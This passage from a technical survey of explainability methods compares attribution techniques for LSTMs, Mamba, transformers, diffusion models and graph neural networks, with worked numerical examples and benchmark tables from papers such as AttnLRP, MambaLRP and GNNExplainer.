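Three of the four rules that conserve relevance did little better than random deletion, so conservation alone does not make an explanation faithful.

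The comparison also included a task where the correct explanation is known. LSTMs with one hidden unit read a sequence of numbers and subtracted the second of two marked numbers from the first. A correct explanation should rise with the first number and fall with the second, so the ideal correlations are 100% and −100%. The signal rule reached 98.5% and −99.3%, and gradient times input did almost as well. Giving half to each factor reached only 7.7% and −28.9%. Occlusion reached 99.0% and −69.0%, perhaps because the networks were never trained on sequences with one of the two numbers missing.

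Some of these researchers had proposed the signal rule themselves, but the arithmetic task left them little room to choose a test that favored the rule. One limit of the rule is that it gives no credit to a word that affects the output only by opening or closing a gate.

### Scoring phrases instead of words

Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, wanted to know how an LSTM combines words. Their method, contextual decomposition, starts from a phrase that the user chooses and splits the state at every step into two parts:

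$$h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t$$

The part β comes from the phrase alone, and the remainder γ comes from everything else, including interactions between the phrase and the other words. The method splits the memory c in the same way and carries both parts through each step to the end of the sentence. The phrase's score for a class is the final β multiplied by that class's output weights.

Two operations make this difficult. One is the squeezing function, since the tanh of a sum is not the sum of the tanhs. Murdoch and his co-authors add the terms in every possible order and average the change each term makes to the output, as Shapley values do. If the phrase contributes 2 to the sum and the rest contributes −1, the output is tanh(1) = 0.76, which splits into 1.24 for the phrase and −0.48 for the rest.

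The other difficulty is the gate. Suppose that an input gate of 0.5 consists of 0.3 from the phrase and 0.2 from the rest, and that new content of 0.6 consists of 0.4 and 0.2. Multiplying out gives

$$0.5 \times 0.6 = \underbrace{0.3\times0.4}_{0.12} + \underbrace{0.3\times0.2 + 0.2\times0.4 + 0.2\times0.2}_{0.18}$$

Only the first product comes from the phrase alone, so β gets 0.12 and γ gets 0.18. The source of the 0.5 would not matter under the gate rule of Arras and colleagues.

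This makes it possible to measure negation by subtracting the scores of "isn't" and "a bad film" from the score of "isn't a bad film". The difference is always 0 for a method that scores a phrase by adding up its word scores. With contextual decomposition, the differences for phrases like this one were clearly separate from those for phrases such as "isn't very interesting", where negation turns praise into criticism. When the differences were computed by leaving words out and rerunning the network, the two groups overlapped around zero.

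Word scores from the earlier methods also tended to take on the sentiment of the whole text. In "used to be my favorite", these methods scored "favorite" as negative or neutral, while contextual decomposition scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative. Murdoch and colleagues then looked for film reviews containing a long passage of the opposite sentiment, and measured how far each method separated positive passages from negative ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, contextual decomposition scored 0.74, the gradient method 0.61 and Integrated Gradients 0.33. Integrated Gradients rated 87% of the positive passages as negative.

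People labeled these passages, so the test measures agreement with human readers, and the LSTM, whose accuracy on whole reviews was 87.2%, may have treated some passages differently. On the subtraction task, where the answer is known, contextual decomposition failed, with correlations of −25.9% and −50.0%. Arras and colleagues suspect that gates close to 0 or 1 make its approximation inaccurate. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) identifies another source of error, the division of credit between a phrase and its interactions with other words. The method seems useful for finding whether a phrase raises or lowers the model's score, but less reliable for measuring by how much.

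### Time steps and channels

Many time series have several channels, such as heart rate, blood pressure and temperature in a hospital record. An explanation then has to identify both the time and the channel that mattered. People can't check a heatmap of these times and channels by eye as they can a heatmap of a photograph, so Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, built data in which they knew which channels were informative at which times.

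Most of their samples were random series with 50 channels and 50 time steps. They added 1 to a chosen block of cells for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. The block could stay in the middle, move between samples, cover most channels for a short time, or cover a few channels for most of the time. Ten such designs and seven kinds of random series gave 70 datasets. They tested ten explanation methods on two kinds of LSTM, a transformer, and a temporal convolutional network, which slides filters along the time axis. To check whether a model had used the cells an explanation highlighted, they replaced them with fresh draws from the original random process. This avoids the unnatural inputs that blacking out pixels creates.

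The methods usually found the right time steps, but within those steps they highlighted almost every channel, whether or not it carried information. The choice of network mattered more than the choice of method, and on the LSTM the methods were hard to distinguish from a random ranking. When Ismail and her co-authors gave the same data as an image to an ordinary convolutional network, the heatmaps picked out the informative cells. The researchers don't know what mechanism causes the difference.

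Their remedy, temporal saliency rescaling, separates the two questions:

1. Set all channels at one time step to 0, recompute the heatmap, and add up how much it changed. Repeat for every time step.
2. For each time step whose change exceeds a threshold, do the same for one channel at a time.
3. Multiply the time score by the channel score.

Applying this procedure to plain gradients on the temporal convolutional network raised the area under the precision–recall curve from 0.331 to 0.399 when the block stayed in the middle, and from 0.225 to 0.335 when it moved. Both results are still far from the maximum of 1, which a map would reach by highlighting all of the informative cells and nothing else. The procedure also takes a lot of computation. If 10 of 50 time steps exceed the threshold, it requires 50 + 10 × 50 = 550 additional heatmaps.

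*WinTSR* (2024) adapts the idea to time windows and tests it on newer models, including one built on a language model. It criticises earlier benchmarks for relying on simple recurrent networks. In a different test, *TimeSliver* (2026) keeps only the highest-ranked time points, sets the rest to 0 in the training and test data, and retrains four architectures. Retraining removes the problem of unnatural inputs, but high accuracy then shows that the points help predict the label, not that the original model used them.

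Synthetic data therefore remain important, and the software package *xaitimesynth* (2026) generates series whose informative parts are known. On one synthetic dataset, *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) found that Integrated Gradients still marks unnecessarily large areas, while the paper's own method concentrates on the peaks that define the class.

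*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) argues that a flat list of scores cannot faithfully explain a time-series model globally, and that a global explanation has to be a directed graph of influences. A rise in blood pressure might matter only if a fall in heart rate came first, and two separate scores cannot express that order. The argument is theoretical, but it implies that better heatmaps alone would not provide a faithful global explanation.

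### The attention matrix inside Mamba

Mamba, a sequence model that Gu and Dao introduced in 2023, brought recurrence back as an alternative to transformers. Its computing cost grows in proportion to the length of the sequence, whereas a transformer's grows with the square. Its core is a selective state-space model:

$$h_t = \bar A_t h_{t-1} + \bar B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

"Selective" means that the network computes Ā, B̄ and C afresh from the input at every step, so it can decide what to keep and what to drop. Once these values are fixed, each output is a weighted sum of the inputs so far. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, write out the weights:

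$$y_t = \sum_{j=1}^{t} \alpha_{t,j}\,x_j, \qquad \alpha_{t,j} = C_t\Big(\prod_{k=j+1}^{t}\bar A_k\Big)\bar B_j$$

If the state is a single number, every B̄ and C is 1, Ā₂ = 0.9 and Ā₃ = 0.5, then y₃ = 0.45·x₁ + 0.5·x₂ + x₃. The weights 0.45, 0.5 and 1 form the third row of a matrix that shows how much each output depends on the current and earlier inputs. Transformers compute such a matrix explicitly, as attention, so explanation methods designed for attention can also be applied to Mamba.

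But Mamba has far more of these matrices. A small vision model of this type has 384 channels per layer, each with its own matrix, while a comparable transformer has 3 attention heads. *LaTIM* (2025) describes a language model with 48 layers and 1,024 channels per layer, which produces about 49,000 matrices for one text. The paper's method rearranges the computation to measure the total contribution of one token (a word or part of a word) to another. Ali and colleagues average the matrices over the channels and multiply the averages across the layers, which is called attention rollout. A second version also uses gradients to make the resulting map specific to a class.

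Ali and his co-authors blacked out image patches in order of relevance and averaged the remaining accuracy, for a Vision Mamba and a vision transformer. When they removed the most relevant patches first, lower accuracy meant a better explanation. Rollout scored 18.8% on Mamba and 20.6% on the transformer, and the class-specific version scored 16.6% and 15.4%. When they removed the least relevant patches first, higher accuracy was better, and the transformer beat Mamba by 43.5% to 41.9% with rollout and by 48.1% to 39.6% with the class-specific version. They note that Mamba may simply be more sensitive to black patches, and that one cannot tell from such numbers which model is easier to explain.

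The matrix also leaves out the layer's convolution and gate. *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (2024) includes both. Even then, the weights depend on the input, and the matrix does not show why they have the values they do.

### Keeping relevance constant in Mamba

*MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) returned to relevance propagation. It started from gradient times input and identified three steps where the total relevance changes. Each step is a product in which both factors depend on the input.

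The first is SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU that multiplies x by σ(x), a number between 0 and 1. At x = 2 its output is 1.76, but gradient times input gives 2.18, because changing x also changes σ(x). MambaLRP treats σ(x) as a constant, so its result matches the output of 1.76. The second is the state-space model, where MambaLRP treats Ā, B̄ and C as constants. The third is the gate that multiplies the state-space output. Gradient times input doubles the relevance there, as in the LSTM, so MambaLRP splits the relevance equally between the two factors. With these changes, an ordinary backward pass produces the explanation and takes about as much compute as gradient times input.

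To test it, Rezaei Jafari and her co-authors removed image patches or words in both orders, least relevant first and most relevant first, and took the difference between the areas under the two curves of the class score. A higher difference is better, and a random ranking scores about 0. These are the results for a Vision Mamba on ImageNet:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Gradient times input | −0.02 |
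| Integrated Gradients | 1.22 |
| Attention rollout | 2.43 |
| Relevance propagation without the three changes | 2.55 |
| Class-specific attention of Ali and colleagues | 2.68 |
| MambaLRP | 4.72 |

The change to the state-space model matters most. Removing it lowers the score from 4.72 to 0.14, while removing the gate rule lowers it to 4.02 and removing the SiLU rule to 4.62. The 4.72 is somewhat inflated because it is the best result from eight combinations of rules for the other layers, chosen by the same score, though even the worst combination reached 4.20. MambaLRP also did best on all four text datasets, and on one photograph it revealed that the model had used a Chinese watermark as a shortcut for classification.

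For Mamba's gate, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also tried giving everything to the signal, the rule that had worked best for the LSTM, and the ImageNet score fell from 4.72 to 3.59. Giving half to each factor had been among the worst choices for the LSTM. A likely reason for the difference is that an LSTM gate only lets through a fraction between 0 and 1, while Mamba's gate has no upper limit and can carry content of its own. So a rule for products does not carry over even from one gated network to another, and researchers had to analyse the new architecture and test the options again.

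*MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026) explains VMamba, a vision state-space model, by comparing each input with a reference, and adds separate rules for the recurrent memory, for normalisation and for pathways that share computations. On two sizes of VMamba, it beat MambaLRP in tests that replaced removed pixels with the average colour. In tests that used a blurred copy instead, it was no worse than MambaLRP on the smaller model and equivalent on the larger one.

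*Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) notes that few studies have examined explanations of Mamba models thoroughly. It is also hard to compare a word's relevance scores before and after replacing an LSTM with a Mamba model, because the two scores follow different rules. A difference between them may come from the rules rather than from what the models learned.

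## How are the predictions of transformers explained?

A transformer computes attention matrices in every layer, and these seem to explain its predictions without a separate explanation method. Much of the research on explaining transformers is about whether to trust these matrices as explanations.

A transformer keeps one vector, a list of numbers, for every token. In a vision transformer a token is a patch of the image, often 16 × 16 pixels. In an attention layer, each token's vector produces a query, a key and a value. The layer compares each token's query with the keys of all tokens, and a function called softmax turns the resulting scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Each token then receives the average of the values under its weights:

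$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad O = AV$$

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all tokens, and d is the length of a key. If a token has weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and the corresponding values are 5 and 2, it receives 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.8. Each layer contains several such matrices, called heads.

The layer adds this result to the token's existing vector through a residual connection. A feed-forward layer then processes each token separately and adds its result in the same way. Many classifiers include an extra classification token and predict from its final vector.

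### The dispute over attention weights

The dispute over whether attention weights explain predictions began with recurrent networks, which used attention before transformers existed. Jain and Wallace (*Attention is not Explanation*, 2019) studied an LSTM that reads a text in both directions and has one state per word. An attention layer gives each state a weight, and the prediction depends on the weighted average of the states. They argued that if the weights explain the prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the prediction.

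They first compared the ranking of words by attention with the ranking by gradient, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation averaged 0.37 on long film reviews and only about 0.1 on posts about hockey and baseball. Comparing attention with the effect of deleting each word gave similarly low values. But when they replaced the LSTM with a simple encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation with the gradient rose to about 0.65 on both datasets. They suspect the LSTM causes the low correlations, because its state at the word "waste" also contains information about the other words.

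They then changed the attention weights while keeping the rest of the network fixed. Randomly shuffling the weights often hardly affected the output, even when one word had carried most of the weight. For each text, they also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the prediction by at most 0.01. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative ones highlighted "was", but the model's output was 0.01 both times. Detecting diabetes in hospital records was an exception, because a few words reveal the diagnosis and moving attention away from them did change the output.

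Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found Jain and Wallace's correlation results convincing, but not their search for alternative weights. The model reduces a film review, which has 179 tokens on average, to a single number, so we should expect many weightings to produce the same number. Jain and Wallace had also detached the weights from the part of the network that computes them, so they had not shown that any trained model would produce the alternatives.

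Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the models needed attention. When they gave all words equal weight, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on news articles, but from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes task. If a model does just as well without attention, changing the weights can't show much about their value as an explanation. They also retrained the LSTM from eight random starting points to see how much the attention weights vary by chance. The weights were stable on short film-review sentences but varied a lot for patients without diabetes, so the alternative weights found for those patients are less striking.

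Next, they trained a complete second model to imitate the first one's predictions while using different attention. On the long film reviews, its F1 score was 0.906, about the same as the original's, although its attention differed by 0.405 out of a maximum of 0.69. A single trained model can therefore produce alternative attention weights for a whole dataset, but for the same change in attention, its predictions changed more than in the text-by-text search.

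Finally, they gave fixed attention weights to a simple network that processes each word without its context, and trained this network on the same task. These are its F1 scores with weights from four sources:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Short reviews | Long reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
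| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's weights were more useful than those the simple network learned on its own, so they contain information about which words matter. The alternative weights were much worse on three of the four datasets.

Both papers therefore allow that attention may be a clue to which words are useful, but neither supports reading an attention heatmap as *the* reason for a prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter warn researchers who want "one true, faithful interpretation". None of these experiments used a transformer, but Jain and Wallace suspected that the problem was states that mix information from many words. Transformers have such states too, and every attention layer adds to the mixing.

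*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why anyone who wants importance scores for the input should prefer attention to methods designed to produce them. It is hard to find a reason other than convenience. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) tested attention as an explanation with people, using only tasks where it agreed well with other importance measures, and still concluded that it did not work. However, whether attention can serve as an explanation is still an active area of research, according to *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026).

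### Following attention through the layers

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tested how well attention weights identify the words that matter to a prediction as a transformer's layers mix information between positions. They trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the answer depends on "key". They compared the classification token's attention to each word with the effect of blanking out that word. The rank correlation was 0.69 in the first layer, −0.11 in the third and 0.29 in the last. By the later layers, the vector at the position of "key" also carries information about other words.

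Their remedy, attention rollout, traces the weights back to the input. It averages each layer's attention over the heads and then averages the result with the identity matrix I, which represents the residual connection. Multiplying the matrices of all L layers gives the rollout:

$$A_\ell = 0.5\,W_\ell + 0.5\,I, \qquad \tilde A = A_L \cdots A_2 A_1$$

With two tokens and the same attention W in two layers, the calculation is

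$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.4\\0.2&0.8\end{pmatrix} \;\rightarrow\; A=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.2\\0.1&0.9\end{pmatrix} \;\rightarrow\; A\,A=\begin{pmatrix}0.66&0.34\\0.17&0.83\end{pmatrix}$$

The 0.34 in the first row is the second token's share in the first token's final vector. It is the sum of the contributions from two paths. Information from the second token can move to the first token in the first layer and stay there in the second (0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16), or it can stay at the second token in the first layer and move to the first token in the second (0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18).

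In the verb experiment, rollout raised the last layer's correlation from 0.29 to 0.71. Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the largest possible flow from the input. Flow reached 0.70, but the computation it needs grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, while rollout's grows with the square. On DistilBERT, a larger pretrained model tested on film reviews, the correlations with the gradient were only 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

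Rollout ignores the value vectors, so a token with an attention weight of 0.4 gets credit even if its value vector is all zeros and it contributes nothing. It also ignores the feed-forward layers and assumes that attention and the residual connection always contribute equally. Because it doesn't take the output into account, it produces the same map for "cat" and "dog" and can't distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of how attention spreads information, not of how the hidden states develop.

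Rollout has a further problem with most language models that generate text, because each token can only use itself and earlier tokens. Suppose there are two tokens and the second always divides its attention equally between them. After averaging with the identity, it keeps 0.75 of its own content per layer. After 12 layers it keeps 0.75¹² ≈ 0.03, and rollout attributes the other 97% to the first token, whatever the two words are. Abnar and Zuidema had warned of this bias towards early tokens and recommended correcting for it. *AtMan* (2023) tested an adapted rollout on generative models. On a question-answering dataset, rollout's mean average precision was 23.1, compared with 73.7 for the paper's own method, which suppresses the attention to one token at a time and records how the output changes.

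### Making the map specific to a class

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, kept the multiplication across layers but replaced the attention weights with scores for one class. For every attention matrix A, they compute the gradient ∇A of the class score and a matrix R of relevances, which they obtain by propagating relevance back from that class. They multiply the two entry by entry, set negative products to 0, average over the heads and add the identity:

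$$\bar A_b = I + \mathrm{mean}_h\big(\nabla A_b \odot R_b\big)^+, \qquad C = \bar A_1 \bar A_2 \cdots \bar A_B$$

Here b is the layer index. Suppose two patches both have a relevance of 0.3, and the gradients for "cat" are 2 and −1. The products are 0.6 and −0.3, so the map keeps 0.6 for the first patch and sets the second to 0. The gradients for "dog" would produce a different map. The row of C for the classification token is the explanation of the prediction.

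The standard rule for propagating relevance creates relevance in attention, as it does at an LSTM's gates, because attention multiplies two matrices that both depend on the input. At residual connections, the rule preserves the total but can split it into huge parts of opposite sign. For example, if the connection adds 100 and −99, a relevance of 1 is split into 100 and −99. Chefer and her co-authors therefore rescale the parts at both the attention multiplications and the residual connections.

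They tested the method on a vision transformer and 50,000 ImageNet photographs. They masked between 10% and 90% of the pixels and averaged the remaining accuracy, in percent:

| Method | Most relevant first (lower is better) | Least relevant first (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 23.99 | 45.55 |
| Rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.06 | 41.52 |
| Relevance propagation, positive shares only | 41.94 | 43.49 |
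| Chefer and colleagues | 17.03 | 54.16 |

The improvement over rollout is fairly small, but the masking test doesn't show the main benefit, the map's ability to distinguish two objects in the same photograph. Among the other methods, only Grad-CAM produced different maps for different classes, and Chefer and colleagues did not find those maps convincing. Positive-only relevance propagation produced nearly the same map for every class, which is consistent with the proof by Sixt and colleagues that such rules converge. Multiplying across the layers also seems to matter less than the gradients and relevances. When Chefer and colleagues used only the layer nearest the output, the first score worsened only from 17.03 to 18.01.

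### Relevance through every operation

Chefer and colleagues' method still obtains its final map from the attention matrices, so it cannot score neurons in feed-forward layers. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) instead extends layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to every operation in a transformer. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early versions of LRP for transformers skipped the feed-forward blocks. In AttnLRP, linear layers use the epsilon rule, and functions of a single number pass their relevance on unchanged. Softmax, matrix products and normalisation required new rules.

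Softmax turns scores x into weights s. Even if all scores are 0, it produces equal weights, so part of its output does not come from the scores. AttnLRP lets a hidden constant absorb that part:

$$R_i^{\text{score}} = x_i\Big(R_i - s_i\sum_j R_j\Big)$$

For example, the scores 2 and 1 give the weights 0.73 and 0.27. If a relevance of 1 arrives at the first weight and none at the second, the first score receives 2 × (1 − 0.73) = 0.54. The second receives 1 × (0 − 0.27 × 1) = −0.27, which is negative because raising the second score would take weight away from the first. The remaining 0.73 goes to the constant. One weakness is that the scores 1 and 0 produce the same weights but receive relevances of 0.27 and 0. The result therefore depends on the choice of zero point, much as it depended on the baseline for the investor.

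For the product of attention weights and values, AttnLRP divides the relevance among the terms of the sum and then splits each term's share equally between the weight and the value. In the earlier example, the output of 3.8 is the sum of 3.0 and 0.8, so the first weight and its value get 1.5 each, and the second weight and its value get 0.4 each. CP-LRP, a 2022 method by Ameen Ali and co-authors, treats the attention weights as constants instead, so the values get the full 3.0 and 0.8. The same choice arises at the gates of recurrent networks, where giving all the relevance to the signal worked best for the LSTM and an equal split worked best for Mamba.

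Normalisation layers divide a token's vector by a measure of its size to keep the numbers in a stable range. If all entries grow by 1%, the divisor does too, and the output stays the same. Gradient times input therefore assigns the entries almost no relevance in total. AttnLRP follows CP-LRP in treating the divisor as a constant, which lets the relevance pass through unchanged. It also adds a mathematical justification for doing so.

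Achtibat and colleagues removed patches or tokens in both orders and measured the area between the two curves, as in the Mamba tests. Higher is better, and random rankings score about 0:

| Method | Vision transformer, ImageNet | Llama 2 7B, film reviews | Llama 2 7B, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| Rollout | 1.31 | −0.64 | −3.49 |
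| Gradient-weighted rollout | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| Kernel SHAP | 4.71 | not run | not run |
| CP-LRP, epsilon rule | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| CP-LRP, gamma rule | 6.06 | not run | not run |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

Gradient-weighted rollout, a later version of the class-specific method, simplifies it by dropping the relevances. Plain rollout did worse than chance on Llama 2, a language model that generates text. This result is consistent with the bias towards early tokens.

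AttnLRP's success on images comes mostly from the gamma rule in the linear layers, not from its new rules for attention. The gamma rule alone raised CP-LRP's score from 2.53 to 6.06, and Achtibat and his co-authors say that tuning γ remains crucial. The new rules made more difference in the language models. On questions about a text passage, the token that AttnLRP ranked highest lay within the marked answer in 96% of cases for Mixtral, which routes tokens through different expert subnetworks, compared with 50% for CP-LRP. On Flan-T5, which has a more standard design, AttnLRP scored 94% and CP-LRP 91%. This test assumes that the models relied only on the marked answer.

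AttnLRP needs about two forward passes and one backward pass, and it also computes relevance scores for internal neurons. When Phi-1.5, a small language model, completed the prompt "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic", AttnLRP identified a relevant neuron that responds to texts about cold. Achtibat and colleagues switched that neuron off and strongly activated another one linked to sweets. The model then said that the ice bear lives in a candy store.

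### Tests on newer models

*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) used AttnLRP to diagnose why language models fail on realistic benchmarks. In removal tests on 60 failures, AttnLRP performed about as well as CP-LRP, without the large advantage it had on Mixtral. Gradient-based scores appeared less faithful than either. In one case, AttnLRP and CP-LRP gave more importance to the words that stated a constraint, such as "not allowed" and "commas".

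Language models that reason before answering pose a different problem because their answers depend on text they have just written. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces importance back through that text to the prompt. Its graphs link pieces of text, whereas other "attribution graphs" link a model's internal features. To test the procedure, the paper combined it with five existing attribution methods and deleted the prompt's sentences in order of importance. Adding the procedure improved the result in all 40 tests on Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B, by 11% on average.

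*Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) applied AttnLRP's rules to transformers trained on biological data. The rules scored 1.283, 0.945 and 5.140 in three comparisons, while gradient times input scored −0.600, −0.121 and 0.268. A negative score means that removing the inputs rated unimportant did more damage than removing those rated important. The paper used the same kind of score to choose the best combination of rules for each architecture, so the comparison somewhat favours relevance propagation.

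Some methods work for one transformer but not another. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses rollout for a standard vision transformer but not for Swin-Tiny, which computes attention within small windows of the image. *GMAR* (2025) modifies rollout for vision transformers by weighting the heads according to their gradients. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) tries to make relevance propagation independent of the architecture by attaching rules to the individual operations, such as additions and multiplications, that software records when a network runs. The paper calls this model-agnostic, but it requires access to the network's internals, so outside researchers can't apply it, or AttnLRP, to commercial models whose weights are secret.

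Nearly all of these scores come from removing parts of the input, and *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that such a test is valid only if the model was trained on inputs with parts missing. Most language models were not trained on prompts full of deleted or blanked-out tokens, so the problem of unnatural inputs arises here too. The paper also criticizes gradients, which describe the effect of tiny changes and may not predict the effect of removing a whole word.

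### Words and regions in image generators

In image generators, attention weights can be used to map words in the prompt to regions of the finished picture. Stable Diffusion starts with noise and removes it step by step, and in its cross-attention layers every location in the image has an attention weight for every word. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, enlarge these weights to the size of the picture and combine them over layers, heads and steps to get one heatmap per word. They tested the maps for nouns by using them to outline objects, and asked people to rate the maps for all kinds of words. The maps for descriptive adjectives were too broad, so the map for "red" in "a red car on a street" might also cover the street. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) selects the heads that respond most to a given visual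 concept instead of averaging all of them, and *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) compares the maps from step to step. All three build their maps from attention weights, so they ignore the value vectors, as rollout does.

### The fifth token

In some transformers, each input represents the same variable in every sample, so its relevance can be averaged over many samples to get a global score. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) does this with absolute relevance in models that forecast several time series at once.

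In text, the fifth token of "The plot was not good" is "good", and the fifth token of "Nobody I know liked it" is "it". The average score of fifth tokens over a thousand reviews would describe neither word. Averaging the scores by word instead of position avoids this, but context can still change a word's role, as it did for "n't" in the LSTM. A language model that writes a 500-token answer to a 1,000-token prompt also makes 500 predictions, each with scores for at least 1,000 tokens. Explaining that answer completely takes more than half a million numbers.

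## How are predictions on graphs explained?

A molecule is a graph, a set of nodes (the atoms) connected by edges (the bonds). Unlike tokens, the atoms have no order. Graph neural networks predict properties of molecules, and they also work on social networks and bank transactions.

Such a network keeps one vector per node, which at first describes only the node itself, such as the atom's element. In each layer, every node receives messages from its neighbours, combines them, and updates its own vector:

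$$h_i^{(l)} = \mathrm{UPDATE}\Big(h_i^{(l-1)},\ \mathrm{AGG}\big\{\mathrm{MSG}(h_i^{(l-1)},h_j^{(l-1)}) : j \in N(i)\big\}\Big)$$

N(i) is the set of node i's neighbours, and AGG is usually a sum or an average. After two layers, a node's vector depends on everything within two edges of it. To classify a whole molecule, the network pools all the node vectors into one and predicts from it.

Nitrobenzene, for example, is a ring of six carbon atoms attached to a nitro group, a nitrogen bonded to two oxygens. Not counting hydrogens, it has nine atoms and nine bonds. Suppose a toy network predicts whether a molecule is mutagenic, meaning it can cause genetic mutations. Every oxygen sends the message 1 and every other atom sends 0, so the nitrogen receives 2. The network then computes ReLU(2 − 1) = 1 for the nitrogen, and the molecule's score is 6 × 1 − 3 = 3, a probability of 95%. If either oxygen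 is missing, the score is −3 and the probability is 5%.

The prediction depends on how the atoms are connected, which a heatmap over the atoms would not show. The heatmap would highlight the nitrogen and the two oxygens, but if the same three atoms were attached to the ring at separate places, the nitrogen would receive no message from an oxygen and the score would be −3. Most explanation methods for graphs therefore return a subgraph, a selection of nodes and edges. The edges have to be judged together, since one bond may matter only because another path closes a ring with it. This makes the search difficult, because a molecule of 35 atoms has at least 34 bonds, and therefore more than 17 billion sets of bonds to choose from.

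### Learning a mask for one graph

Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, look for the small subgraph G_S and the few node features X_S that contain the most information about the network's prediction Y:

$$\max_{G_S}\; H(Y) - H(Y \mid G_S, X_S)$$

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is constant for a trained network, so the best subgraph is the one that leaves the network most certain when it receives nothing else. Instead of trying every subgraph, GNNExplainer gives each edge an adjustable strength between 0 and 1, which scales the messages along that edge. With a size penalty, the task is

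$$\min_{M,F}\; -\log P\big(\hat y \mid A\odot\sigma(M),\ X\odot F\big) + \lambda\sum_{(j,k)}\sigma(M_{jk})$$

Here ŷ is the predicted class, A is the matrix of edges, and M holds one number per edge, which σ maps to between 0 and 1. F is a similar mask over the node features X, and λ is the penalty for keeping an edge. Another term pushes the edge strengths towards 0 or 1. Gradient descent adjusts both masks while the network's weights stay fixed, and a threshold then removes the weak edges. Because a feature can matter even when its value is 0, GNNExplainer replaces hidden features with values drawn from the data instead of zeros.

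In the toy network, with λ = 0.1, the objective favours the nitro group:

| Bonds in the explanation | Probability with only these bonds | Probability without them | Objective (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Both nitrogen–oxygen bonds | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| One nitrogen–oxygen bond | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3.15 |
| The six ring bonds | 0.05 | 0.95 | 3.65 |

Gradient descent may not find this minimum. If every bond starts with a strength of 0.4, the nitrogen receives only 0.8 and its ReLU outputs 0. The slope is also 0, so only the size penalty affects the bond strengths, and all nine shrink toward 0. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their derivation assumes a convex function, which a neural network is not, but report that gradient descent often finds a good explanation anyway.

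They also argued that gradients were unsuitable for graphs, because an edge is either present or absent and a gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes. They thought attention was no better, because some graph networks use the same edge attention weights for every node's prediction, although an edge may be essential for one node and irrelevant to another. GNNExplainer is still closer to gradient methods than these arguments suggest. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) proves that, when the neighbours' contributions add up, GNNExplainer's objective without the size penalty keeps exactly the edges with a positive gradient times input.

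### Shared masks, searches and walks

GNNExplainer learns a new mask for each prediction, whereas PGExplainer trains one small network to produce the masks for all graphs. PGExplainer joins the vectors of an edge's two nodes and computes from them the probability of keeping that edge (Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues, *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*, 2021). During training, it samples masks from these probabilities and adjusts the small network so that the masked graphs preserve the original predictions. It can then explain a new molecule immediately, but it may do badly on graphs unlike those it was trained on. According to *Towards Comprehensive and Prerequisite-Free Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* (2025), methods that fit each graph separately don't have this problem.

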